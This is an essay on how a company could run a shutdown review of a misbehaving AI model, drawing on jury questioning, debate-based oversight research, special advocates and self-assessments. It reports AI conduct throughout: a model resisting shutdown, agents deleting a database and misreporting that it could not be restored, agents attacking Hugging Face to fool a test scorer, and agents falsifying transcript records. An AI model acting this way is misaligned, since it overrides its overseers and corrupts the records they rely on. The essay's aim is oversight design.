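The successor's sample of sessions has to be large enough to find what her predecessor left out. If the predecessor left something out in one of every 20 sessions, a successor who reads 45 randomly chosen sessions has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). If she notices only 70% of the omissions in her sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 80%. Because the successor is also reading the model's own words, she should go through the logs and note what happened before she reads the model's explanation.

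The proposed ban on transferring model-whisperers to other posts would rule out most rotation, but a company could still move them between models or have them review transcripts from models they have never talked with.

A ten-day review has to fit the same steps into a few days. Two interviewers question the model for the first five days. A third, who has never talked with it, spends the fourth and fifth days reading the logs and transcripts, writes her assessment, and replaces one of the first two interviewers on the sixth. A company that can't spare a third interviewer should at least have someone reread the transcripts before the vote.

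### When the model remembers its interviewers

Many commercial chatbots now keep information from earlier conversations. If the model under review does this, it can learn which approach worked on an interviewer and use it again. It can also remind her of a promise, or tell her successor that she always allowed something. The relationship then resembles Abbink's fixed pairs, in which each side could reward the other over many rounds.

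Rotation also has a drawback if the model remembers past interviews. After five years of annual handovers, the model could have a record of ten interviewers, while the newest interviewer has only a few weeks' experience with the model. Frequent rotation would leave the less experienced party to ask the questions. The simplest solution is to switch memory off for interviews and start each session from the same saved state. If the company can't do that, it should clear the stored memories of past interviewers at every handover. It should first save a copy for the file, because what the model recorded about its interviewers may be important evidence.

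The company should keep interview transcripts out of its training data. Even with memory switched off, a model later trained on them could learn how particular interviewers write and what they respond to. Interviewers can also leave out their names and use standard wording, so that a model that does remember them has more trouble telling them apart.

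## Putting the deciders' questions to the system through others

The three executives can't talk with the model, but they can still use *mediated questioning*, in which the deciders write questions, someone else puts them to the system, and the answers come back in the file. Courts have long used similar methods.

### Jurors who write questions for witnesses

In most American trials the jurors listen in silence, but some judges let them submit written questions for witnesses. In Arizona, a juror hands an unsigned question to the bailiff. The judge discusses it with both sides' lawyers where the jury can't hear and decides whether the rules of evidence allow it. If they do, the judge asks the witness the question, sometimes in different words. The lawyers may then ask follow-up questions.

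*Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) reports on 50 civil trials filmed in Tucson, including the juries' deliberations. The jurors submitted 829 questions, with an average of 16.6 and a median of 10 per trial, and the judges let witnesses answer 76% of them. The process added 33.6 minutes to the average trial. Discussing the questions with the lawyers took 15.1 of those minutes, longer than asking and answering them.

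About 28% of the questions were requests for a definition or a background fact. In another 42%, jurors tried to cross-check a witness's claim by looking for something to compare it with. In one malpractice case, a juror asked how long paralysis would take to appear after nerve damage, and a defence expert answered that it would appear immediately. The jurors returned to this point three times, concluded that the treatment had not caused the paralysis, and decided for the defendant.

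Critics fear that jurors who ask questions will start to take sides. A judge who defends the practice in Judicature recalls no argumentative question from jurors in any trial he or she presided over. Diamond and colleagues classed only 8.3% of jurors' questions as argumentative, and 30 of the 50 trials had none. Ten came from a single trial, and one juror probably wrote eight of those. In a review of an AI system, one executive with a strong opinion might write most of the slanted questions.

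The Arizona study had no comparison group. Heuer and Penrod created one in *Trial Complexity* (1994) by randomly choosing which of 75 civil and 85 criminal trials would allow written questions. Jurors who could ask questions rated themselves better informed. In 1996 their *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* reported no harmful consequences in this experiment or an earlier one. But feeling better informed is weak evidence of deciding correctly, since the students who interviewed people giving random answers also thought they had learned something.

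Diamond and colleagues describe a pilot project in federal courts in which jurors asked questions only if the judge kept inviting them. Jurors submitted questions in all 20 trials where the judge mentioned questions again during the trial, but in none of seven others where the judge mentioned them only at the start. Only 38% of the jurors in those seven trials later reported that they had been allowed to ask questions. The contact lead should therefore ask each executive for questions whenever new material enters the file, and an executive who has none should confirm that in writing.

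### Examiners with written lists

In the twelfth century, English church courts often settled disputes by having members of the community swear that a party was telling the truth. *The Procedure and Practice of Witness Testimony in English Ecclesiastical Courts, c.1193–1300* (2020) reports that by the end of the thirteenth century, academic church law depended almost entirely on witnesses and had rules for examining them and resolving contradictions. Under this Roman-canon procedure, an examiner put a written list of questions to each witness alone, and the judge decided from the record.

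Questioning each witness alone made it harder for them to coordinate their accounts. The parties saw the testimony only after the examiner had heard every witness, because a party who knew where the evidence was weak might find someone to lie about that point.

The Court of Chancery, which heard English disputes over trusts and inheritances, used a similar method. *Beyond the Bill* (2026), a local historian's account of a seventeenth-century inheritance dispute, describes how each side wrote questions, which court-appointed commissioners put to witnesses under oath. The National Archives' *Chancery* catalogue lists 107 bundles of such questions, dated from 1598 to 1852.

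The secrecy that protected the testimony also made it hard to test. A lawyer had to write questions for the other side's witness without knowing what that witness had said, so he tried to cover every possibility, which made the lists of questions long and expensive. If a witness gave an evasive answer, the examiner generally went on to the next question. In 1852 Parliament replaced the lists with oral questioning before an examiner, where both sides' lawyers could attend and cross-examine.

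A company can easily get the benefit of the old procedure by using fresh sessions. But executives who send one list of questions and receive one set of answers would repeat Chancery's mistake. They need to see some answers before they write their last questions.

### One adviser or two opponents

AI researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a judge who lacks the facts has to rely on an expert who knows them. In *consultancy*, one expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers usually make the expert defend the wrong answer half the time. In *debate*, two experts argue for opposite answers.

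*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with questions about science fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges had not. The experts could argue freely and reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which all the experts were AI systems. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

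| Study | Experts | Judges | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI systems | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | AI systems | 54% | 76% |

In the first study, human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, which argued badly for false answers and kept repeating quotations. Newer models have out-persuaded elite debaters on political issues, so the human result is probably the better guide to what a current model could do. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became less accurate when advisers were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were.

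Forcing an adviser to be wrong half the time makes consultancy look worse than it would in practice. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also tested advisers who defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. These advisers were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task, but the AI judges believed wrong advisers about as often as right ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, and still cites these three studies as the evidence on how such judges perform.

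Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy on all nine of their tasks, which included mathematics and logic. Debate was not clearly better than letting the judge answer without any expert, except when the experts had a text that the judge couldn't see. On those tasks, judges did best when they were given the text. This is a reason to give the executives in a review the logs as well as competing arguments about them.

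### Judges who ask and judges who only read

Khan and colleagues ran debates with human judges and found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. They also tested something close to mediated questioning, in which an AI system questioned a single adviser and a person then read the transcript and decided. People who read a debate instead did significantly better.

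Questions probably matter more when there is only one adviser. In Michael and colleagues' study, 52% of judges' mistakes with a single human adviser involved failing to get key evidence from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. An opposing adviser would have had a reason to reveal that evidence without being asked. When Khan and colleagues let AI judges continue for up to six rounds, the extra rounds improved accuracy with one adviser but not in debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three with either method, so the benefit of extra rounds is uncertain.

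The executives should therefore lose little by not asking questions themselves if the file already includes a challenge to the model's account from somebody well informed. Without one, they depend much more on their own questions. The simplest remedy is for the engineering lead to attach a written correction or rebuttal to every answer the model gives.

Judges also tend to stop too soon. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study decided after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they stopped right after changing sides, before anyone could respond to their new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

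These experiments are only a rough guide to a shutdown review. Each question had one correct answer, and the text that settled it was available to the experts. Genuine quotations also helped a great deal. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did worst when they saw arguments without quotations, and did better with quotations alone than with both. In a review, log entries could serve the same purpose.

### A procedure for the review

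The following steps use the roles and the no-contact rule that the company already has.

1. An executive writes a question and a private note of what each possible answer would mean for her vote. If no answer would change her vote, she drops the question. The review officer keeps the note until the answers arrive.
2. The contact lead removes anything that hints at her opinion and writes several versions of the question. The executive confirms that each answer in her note is still a possible answer to the new versions.
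3. The contact lead records how many sessions the staff will run with each version before the first one begins.
4. The interviewers put each version to separate sessions that start from the same saved state. They see only the final wording, and they don't improvise.
5. The contact lead sends all three executives the original question, the final versions, a count of the answers, every transcript and the relevant logs. The engineering lead's response comes with them.
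6. The executives send at least one round of follow-up questions, on a date fixed at the start of the review.

The private note makes an executive decide what an answer would mean before she sees it. Without the note, she could treat a confession as proof of honesty and a denial as proof of innocence, and so favour the model whatever it answered.

### One question from start to finish

On the third day of the review, one of the executives asks, "Did the model know it was stealing from a real company?" Her private note lists three possibilities. If the model thought the server was part of the test, she would return the model to service with the network fixed and outside servers clearly labelled. If it knew the server belonged to another firm, she would vote to shut the model down. If the answers don't settle the matter, she wants the engineers to test whether a clear label would stop the model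 from stealing.

The contact lead removes the word "stealing" because it would show the model which answer is dangerous. He writes one open version of the question and two that lean in opposite directions. The company saved the session in which the incident happened, and the interviewers run 24 copies of it, each starting just after the model copied the files. The invented results below show how many copies gave each answer about the other firm's server.

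| Question put to the model | Part of the test | Another firm's | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every server you connected to and who you thought owned it. | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Which of these servers belonged to the test? | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Which of these servers belonged to someone outside the test? | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The executives receive the results on the fifth day. A single interview would probably have produced a reassuring answer if it had used the second question and a damaging one if it had used the third. The model's answers depend so heavily on the wording that the executives can learn little from them about what it knew. The engineering lead adds that, according to the log, the model opened a page with the other firm's name on it four minutes before it copied the files. It therefore had the information, but the name does not appear in its written reasoning from those minutes.

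The executive's note calls for a test in this case, so she uses the follow-up round to request one. The engineers build 40 isolated replicas of the server, 20 that display the name of an invented outside firm and 20 that display no name. The model copies files from 11 of the named servers and 12 of the unnamed ones.

The owner's name made almost no difference, although 20 runs of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The model may also have recognised the replicas as a test and behaved more freely than it would elsewhere. Still, the executive had planned to rely on clear labels and now has no evidence that they work. Her original question also mattered less than she thought, because a model that ignores the owner's name may take the files whether or not it knows whose they are.

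### Where the procedure can go wrong

Questions can reveal what worries the person asking them. In 20 of the 50 Arizona trials, a lawyer's closing argument referred to questions the jurors had submitted. This is useful in court, where both lawyers can address the jurors' doubts. But a model could infer the executives' doubts from even neutrally worded questions and shape its answers around them. Using fresh sessions prevents the model from seeing earlier questions, and the interviewers can reduce the risk further by asking about all the servers, not just the one that matters.

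The interviewers may also guess what the executives are worried about. An interviewer who wants the model to survive could ask the question in a friendlier tone or add a helpful introduction. The simplest protection is to have software send the exact wording, so the interviewers only watch the session and note anything unusual.

The contact lead might soften a question while claiming to make it neutral. Some changes are legitimate. In one Arizona trial, a juror wanted to ask whether the plaintiff's stamina had returned to its pre-injury level, and the judge added "based on your observation of her", which limited the question to what the witness could know. But if the contact lead changed the executive's question to "Please describe how you handled the files", the model could answer fully without mentioning who owned them. The executive would notice the change when she compared the new wording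 with her note. Both versions should also stay in the file so that the other two executives can compare them.

Unlike a judge, the contact lead shouldn't be able to refuse a question. Arizona judges blocked every question about insurance because the law keeps that subject from juries, but the executives are allowed to know anything about the model. If a question would reveal something the model shouldn't learn, such as a plan to retrain it, the engineers should answer it from the logs as far as they can.

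Staff can distort the results by choosing which answers to return. Suppose they run 30 sessions and ten produce damaging answers. If they leave out six of those and report the other 24 sessions, the share of damaging answers falls from 33% to 17%, although every transcript they send is genuine. Recording the number of sessions in advance lets the review officer detect this by comparing that number with the automatically saved transcripts. Crashed sessions should stay in the count, with an explanation.

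Delay is the hardest problem to avoid. A judge can screen a juror's question in a few minutes, whereas each round in the example takes two or three days. The executives have ten days, which is enough for about two rounds and time to read the results. They should send their most important questions by the third day, even if the file is incomplete, and use the second round for anything the first leaves unresolved.

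## Appointing a human advocate for the system

So far nobody in the review has the job of looking for evidence in the model's favour. The interviewers report its answers, and the engineering lead corrects them. Suppose an engineer had told the model, in its test instructions, to fetch certain files "by any available route". That would partly excuse what the model did, but the engineers would have little reason to mention it, because it would shift the blame to them. An *advocate*, a person appointed to present the system's case to the deciders, would look for such evidence.

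The contact staff shouldn't also act as the model's advocate. Once an interviewer has argued for the model, the executives can't tell which findings she reported because they help its case.

Some philosophers would add that the model's own interests may count. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether destroying an AI system that is a *moral patient*, meaning that it matters morally in its own right, would be comparable to killing an animal. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that personhood is a better basis for moral standing than the capacity to feel, because the dispute over AI feelings shows no sign of ending. A company can appoint an advocate without choosing among these views, since shutting down a safe model is a mistake under any of them.

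### The case against an advocate

An advocate may pass the model's persuasion on to the people deciding its fate. Separation does little to protect them from a slanted selection of true facts, and an advocate's job is to select favourable facts. If she can also quote the model, she will quote its most persuasive answers. If staff collect one answer from each of 24 sessions and the answers' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the most persuasive one will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the mean.

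The advocate may also have come to side with the model by talking with it. eWeek's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, fears people will believe in the illusion of conscious AI so strongly that they campaign for AI rights. One campaign group, Ufair, grew out of a Texas businessman's conversations with his chatbot. It aims to protect AI systems from deletion, according to Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?*, a summary of a Guardian report. A company should not choose an advocate who became convinced through such conversations, although Ufair's origin doesn't prove the group wrong.

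The invented figures from the worked calculation show that an advocate has to prevent needless shutdowns without preventing many justified ones. Four in five models are safe, and keeping an unsafe model causes ten times the loss of shutting down a safe one. An advocate who halved the share of safe models shut down, from 25% to 12.5%, would reduce the company's expected loss by 0.8 × 0.125 × 1 = 0.10 per review. If she also reduced the share of unsafe models shut down from 70% to 65%, the added loss of 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.10 would cancel that gain.

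The advocate must therefore save half of the safe models that the executives would have shut down, while saving fewer than one in 14 of the unsafe ones. If counting the model's interests doubles the harm of a needless shutdown, the limit rises to one in seven. Evidence that the executives can check should help safe models more than unsafe ones, whereas eloquence would help both alike.

### Special advocates in closed hearings

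In some British cases, the government relies on evidence that the other party may not see. A *special advocate*, a barrister with security clearance, attends the closed hearings in that party's place. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates* (2025) explains that special advocates represent the excluded person's interests but take no instructions from that person and are not accountable to them. A government law officer appoints them. In a company, the review officer should appoint the system's advocate, since executives could choose someone weak.

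Under the English court rule *Special advocate* (2016), the advocate may talk freely with the party until the secret material arrives. After that, she needs the court's permission to send the party any message about the case. The court shows the proposed message to the government, which can object. The party may still write to her through a lawyer, but without permission she may only acknowledge receipt.

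This rule stops secrets from reaching the party, but it doesn't stop the party from persuading the advocate. If a company copied it, the log entries its interviewers are holding back would stay secret from the system, but the system could still influence the advocate's judgement.

The rule also prevents the advocate from asking the party to explain a secret accusation. Sir Duncan Ouseley's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* acknowledges that this makes cross-examination harder, but adds that the party often could not say anything useful about the secret issues anyway. A company can avoid most of the problem by having interviewers show the model the secret log entry in one fresh session and record its explanation, without revealing the entry in any other session.

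Advocates also need practical support. *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) reports that in April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments until the government fixed defects in the system. They said they had too little support and that the government had not answered Ouseley's November 2022 recommendations. Ouseley knew of only one case under the 2013 law he reviewed in which a special advocate had called expert witnesses. An advocate who can't produce evidence can only criticise the other side's, so in a review of an AI system, she should have an engineer's help and the right to request tests.

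### Wishes, interests and the Promoter of the Faith

When an American court decides whether to remove a child from home, it commonly appoints a *guardian ad litem* to argue for the child's best interests, which may differ from the child's wishes. If a child wants to return to a violent parent, for example, the guardian may argue against it.

Both halves of that role are harder with a model. Its stated wishes may reflect how its developer trained it to answer. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. Different copies may also express different wishes, and it isn't obvious which copy the advocate would represent. Lawfare distinguishes the trained model, which persists whether or not anyone is using it, from the instances that begin and end with each conversation. A guardian could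 set the wishes aside and argue for the model's best interests, but nobody knows what, if anything, is good for a model.

From 1587, the Catholic Church appointed an advocate to argue against, rather than for, each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. This official was the Promoter of the Faith, popularly called the devil's advocate. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that the role was meant to balance the bias that most of the people deciding had towards the candidate. The Church dropped the traditional role in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It concluded that his argument was irrelevant.

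The Church's practice suggests giving an advocate to whichever side the deciders are inclined to reject. If a model earns the company a lot of money, executives may already want to keep it, and then the review needs a critic more than a defender. After a public scandal, they may want to get rid of it. The review officer can find out which way they lean by asking each executive privately at the start.

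### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Research on devil's advocates gives a reason to doubt that an appointed advocate would help much. In Nemeth's first experiment, each participant sat behind a partition and used a computer to discuss compensation for an injured person with group members whose messages were scripted. Two members agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had assigned the role of devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

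Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the opinion they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of assigned dissent. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. Even that version did not match sincere dissent, the only condition in which participants produced more solutions to a management problem. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't persuade her to change her position.

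Other experiments also favour real disagreement, though not always on its own. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups were less prone to look only for supporting information when their members disagreed from the start, and assigning a devil's advocate helped less. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups put less additional money into a losing choice when they had both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate.

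None of these studies measured whether people reached the right verdict on disputed facts. Nemeth's scripts gave the assigned critic and the sincere one the same arguments, so neither could bring in new evidence. Researchers also assigned the sides in the debate experiments, but two opposing debaters usually helped the judges, probably because they could reveal genuine quotations. An appointed advocate may therefore be good at finding the engineer's instructions but poor at getting the executives to reconsider their opinions.

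A sincere advocate would do better at the second task, but the employee who most sincerely believes that the model should survive may be an interviewer won over by talking with it. The review officer can reduce this risk by giving the logs and test results, without transcripts, to several people who have never talked with the model, and asking each how they would vote. If one of them would keep the model, that person can serve as the advocate and present their own opinion. Nobody has tested whether executives would treat the advocate as a sincere dissenter or as another person playing a part. If none would keep it, the officer should tell the executives so and appoint someone to look for favourable evidence anyway.

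### What Anthropic does when it retires a model

The closest existing practice is to interview the model directly. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences it has about future models, but did not promise to act on them. The company also promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists.

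One of its motives was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown when the scenario left it no other option. If a model knew it had an advocate, it might likewise have less reason to act for itself, but there is no direct evidence for this.

Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement, but included requests for the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

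Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. The interviewers suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic began posting its essays and kept the model available to paying customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* says the company chose Opus 3 for this exception because it was popular, and has made no similar commitment for later models.

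The blog shows how hard it is to separate a model's wishes from its interviewers' ideas. Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview and the model's trust in Anthropic can bias the answers. It also holds these interviews when it has already decided to retire the model, usually because of cost. The model in the example faces shutdown for misconduct, and its case has to reach the company's executives before they vote. It is also a new model still being tested, so a promise like Anthropic's to keep the weights might not cover it. If the company keeps them anyway, it can reverse a mistaken shutdown, and the advocate has less to prevent.

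Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows Claude to express strong disagreement "through legitimate channels" but forbids it to lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent a pause. In return, Anthropic promises to try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and to seek its feedback on major decisions that might affect it. If that feedback goes directly to the people who vote on a shutdown, it bypasses any barrier between them and the model. A company that wanted both the feedback and the barrier could send the model's objections to the advocate, who would look for evidence that supports them.

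The essay *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic always consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, before changing that document, and say publicly if it overrides either. This would give a model a say in its developer's rules but not a representative in a shutdown review. Requiring executives to acknowledge overrides would still be useful in such a review, because they could not simply ignore the advocate's main points if they had to answer them in writing. Almost all the experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* opposed legislating on digital minds for now, so if lawmakers listen to them, legislation is unlikely to require an advocate soon.

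### Terms for the appointment

In the example, the advocate should work from the file and not talk with the model. She can send it questions through the contact lead, as the executives do, so she loses little except the chance to improvise. She should list the favourable evidence in the logs before she reads any transcript. She shouldn't submit a defence that the model wrote, because the executives would then be reading the model's persuasion under her name.

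The advocate should argue the best case for keeping the model in some form of service, regardless of its stated preferences. If full service is indefensible, she should propose restricting or retraining the model. The contact staff can report its stated preferences separately as a count, such as that it objected to shutdown in 9 of 20 sessions. If the advocate relies on a log entry, she must also disclose any entry she knows of that contradicts it.

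If the advocate has no opponent, the executives hear only one side argued. The engineering lead can correct technical errors, but he may have his own reasons to want the model back in service. The company should therefore appoint a second person to argue for shutdown, with the same access to the file and the same deadline. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared a single devil's advocate with two opposing cases in 25 planning groups. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer over their plans, so two opposing cases may suit a ten-day review. Each side could have 1,500 words and one reply, so that neither wins by sheer number of claims, and would have to support every factual claim with a log entry or test result.

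The advocate's pay is harder to get right. An assigned devil's advocate has little to gain from challenging the majority vigorously and often fails to, according to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard. A bonus for saving the model would give her a reason to argue hard, but it would also reward her for hiding evidence against the model. An employee may also fear for her career if she defends a model that her chief executive wants gone. An outsider on a fixed fee avoids both problems, and the review officer can decide whether to hire her again by checking how many of her factual claims held up after the other side replied.

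## Handling self-assessments and incident explanations the system wrote

A *self-assessment* is a document in which an AI system describes or explains its own conduct, abilities or risks. The advocate may not submit a defence that the model wrote, but the model's writing can still reach the three executives because the no-contact rule exempts anything the contact lead places in the file. An engineer might ask the model to explain the incident and attach its answer, or paste its summary of a long log into a report. The executives would then read the model's version of events without breaking the rule, and written arguments keep much of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

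### Where a model's words enter the file

Developers already use models to produce many of the documents that a review would need. Explanations of incidents are the easiest to get, since an engineer only has to ask the model. Model-written summaries of logs are harder to avoid, because nobody has time to read all the logs. When staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators left most of the reading to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

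According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of Anthropic's risk reports includes Claude's review of that report. For the review, Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code.

Some published figures depend on a model's ratings of its own work. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts of Claude's conversations, including how successful it had been. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

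Finally, a model may comment on its evaluation. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it. Such a remark could lead an executive reviewing the model to excuse its bad conduct as play-acting. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model could not have undermined the assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks, but that argument weakens as models improve.

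### A true confession and a false explanation

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent admitted the deletion and said it had panicked. It also told him he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

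Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, and he disproved the agent's claim about restoring it by trying. No record could show whether the agent had experienced anything like the panic it described. Admitting the deletion made the rest of the account more believable, because a system that has confessed to something so serious seems to have no reason to mislead anyone about the repair. The false claim may have been a mistake about what the restore function did rather than a lie.

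OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to give better accounts of themselves. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers asked it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model listed every instruction the answer should have followed, judged whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any doubtful decisions. A separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

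The 4.4% figure is worded as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations (0.044/0.5). If it broke them in only a tenth of cases, it failed to confess 44%. An executive who reads 4.4% as the chance that the model fails to confess a violation could therefore badly underestimate that chance.

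OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. In another experiment, the model learned to fool a weak grader with its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and its training runs were small.

The result may not carry over to the model in the example, which may never have had this training. The method also depends on training not penalizing the model for an admission, whereas an admission during a review can lead to shutdown. If the company later trained models on the file and the verdict, it could teach them that confessing is dangerous. This is another reason to keep review material out of training data.

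*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of methods for making models more honest, using models that make statements they believe to be false. The best methods were additional training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. Even a method that worked perfectly would make a model truthful only to the best of its knowledge, so it might not have helped Lemkin.

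### How investigators read the Hugging Face records

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack were in much the same position as executives behind a barrier. They couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to work from transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

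The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible did not depend on anything the agents wrote about themselves. OpenAI's technical report says its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The newsletter *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the company did this with a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, after other providers' safeguards failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers. The model used to analyze the attack therefore had no part in it, though this was largely accidental.

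The investigators found it harder to establish why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in August. But METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, METR's AI analysts found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysts had to choose a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for roughly 60 and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications closely.

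This disagreement would matter in a review because an agent that steals an answer has cheated on one test, while one that learns to fool the scorer could also make its later test results unreliable.

The agents' reasons could also be sincere but mistaken. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they worked hard to get around it. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. An agent that honestly explained why it attacked Hugging Face might have described an obstacle that did not exist.

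METR found that agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these falsifications were small, obvious tests, but METR notes that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI, though the graders and monitors may use a different record.

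The agents apparently didn't try to alter their written reasoning, and one speculated that nobody was logging it. Reasoning that a model doesn't expect anyone to read is probably better evidence of its aims than an explanation it writes for investigators, although such reasoning can also contain mistakes.

Using Sol as an analyst caused further problems. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as diagnostics. Sol's first write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another copy of Sol to check the write-up, it replied that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it. METR saw no sign that either copy was lying but could not rule it out. METR also says people could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

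METR checked some results by hand or against other records. To find out how complete its transcripts were, it randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that produced each one. A company can test a summary similarly, by choosing random entries from the raw log and checking whether the summary covers or contradicts them.

### The 737 MAX and the company's own safety assessments

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it relied on Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification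 documents detailing this change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data activated MCAS on two flights that then crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's assessment had become out of date, and an AI system's self-assessment can too when engineers retrain the model or give it new tools. Boeing also left out unfavourable evidence. It assumed that pilots would react to a fault of this kind within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. A regulator who receives only the conclusion can't discover a result like that, so the file should also include the underlying tests.

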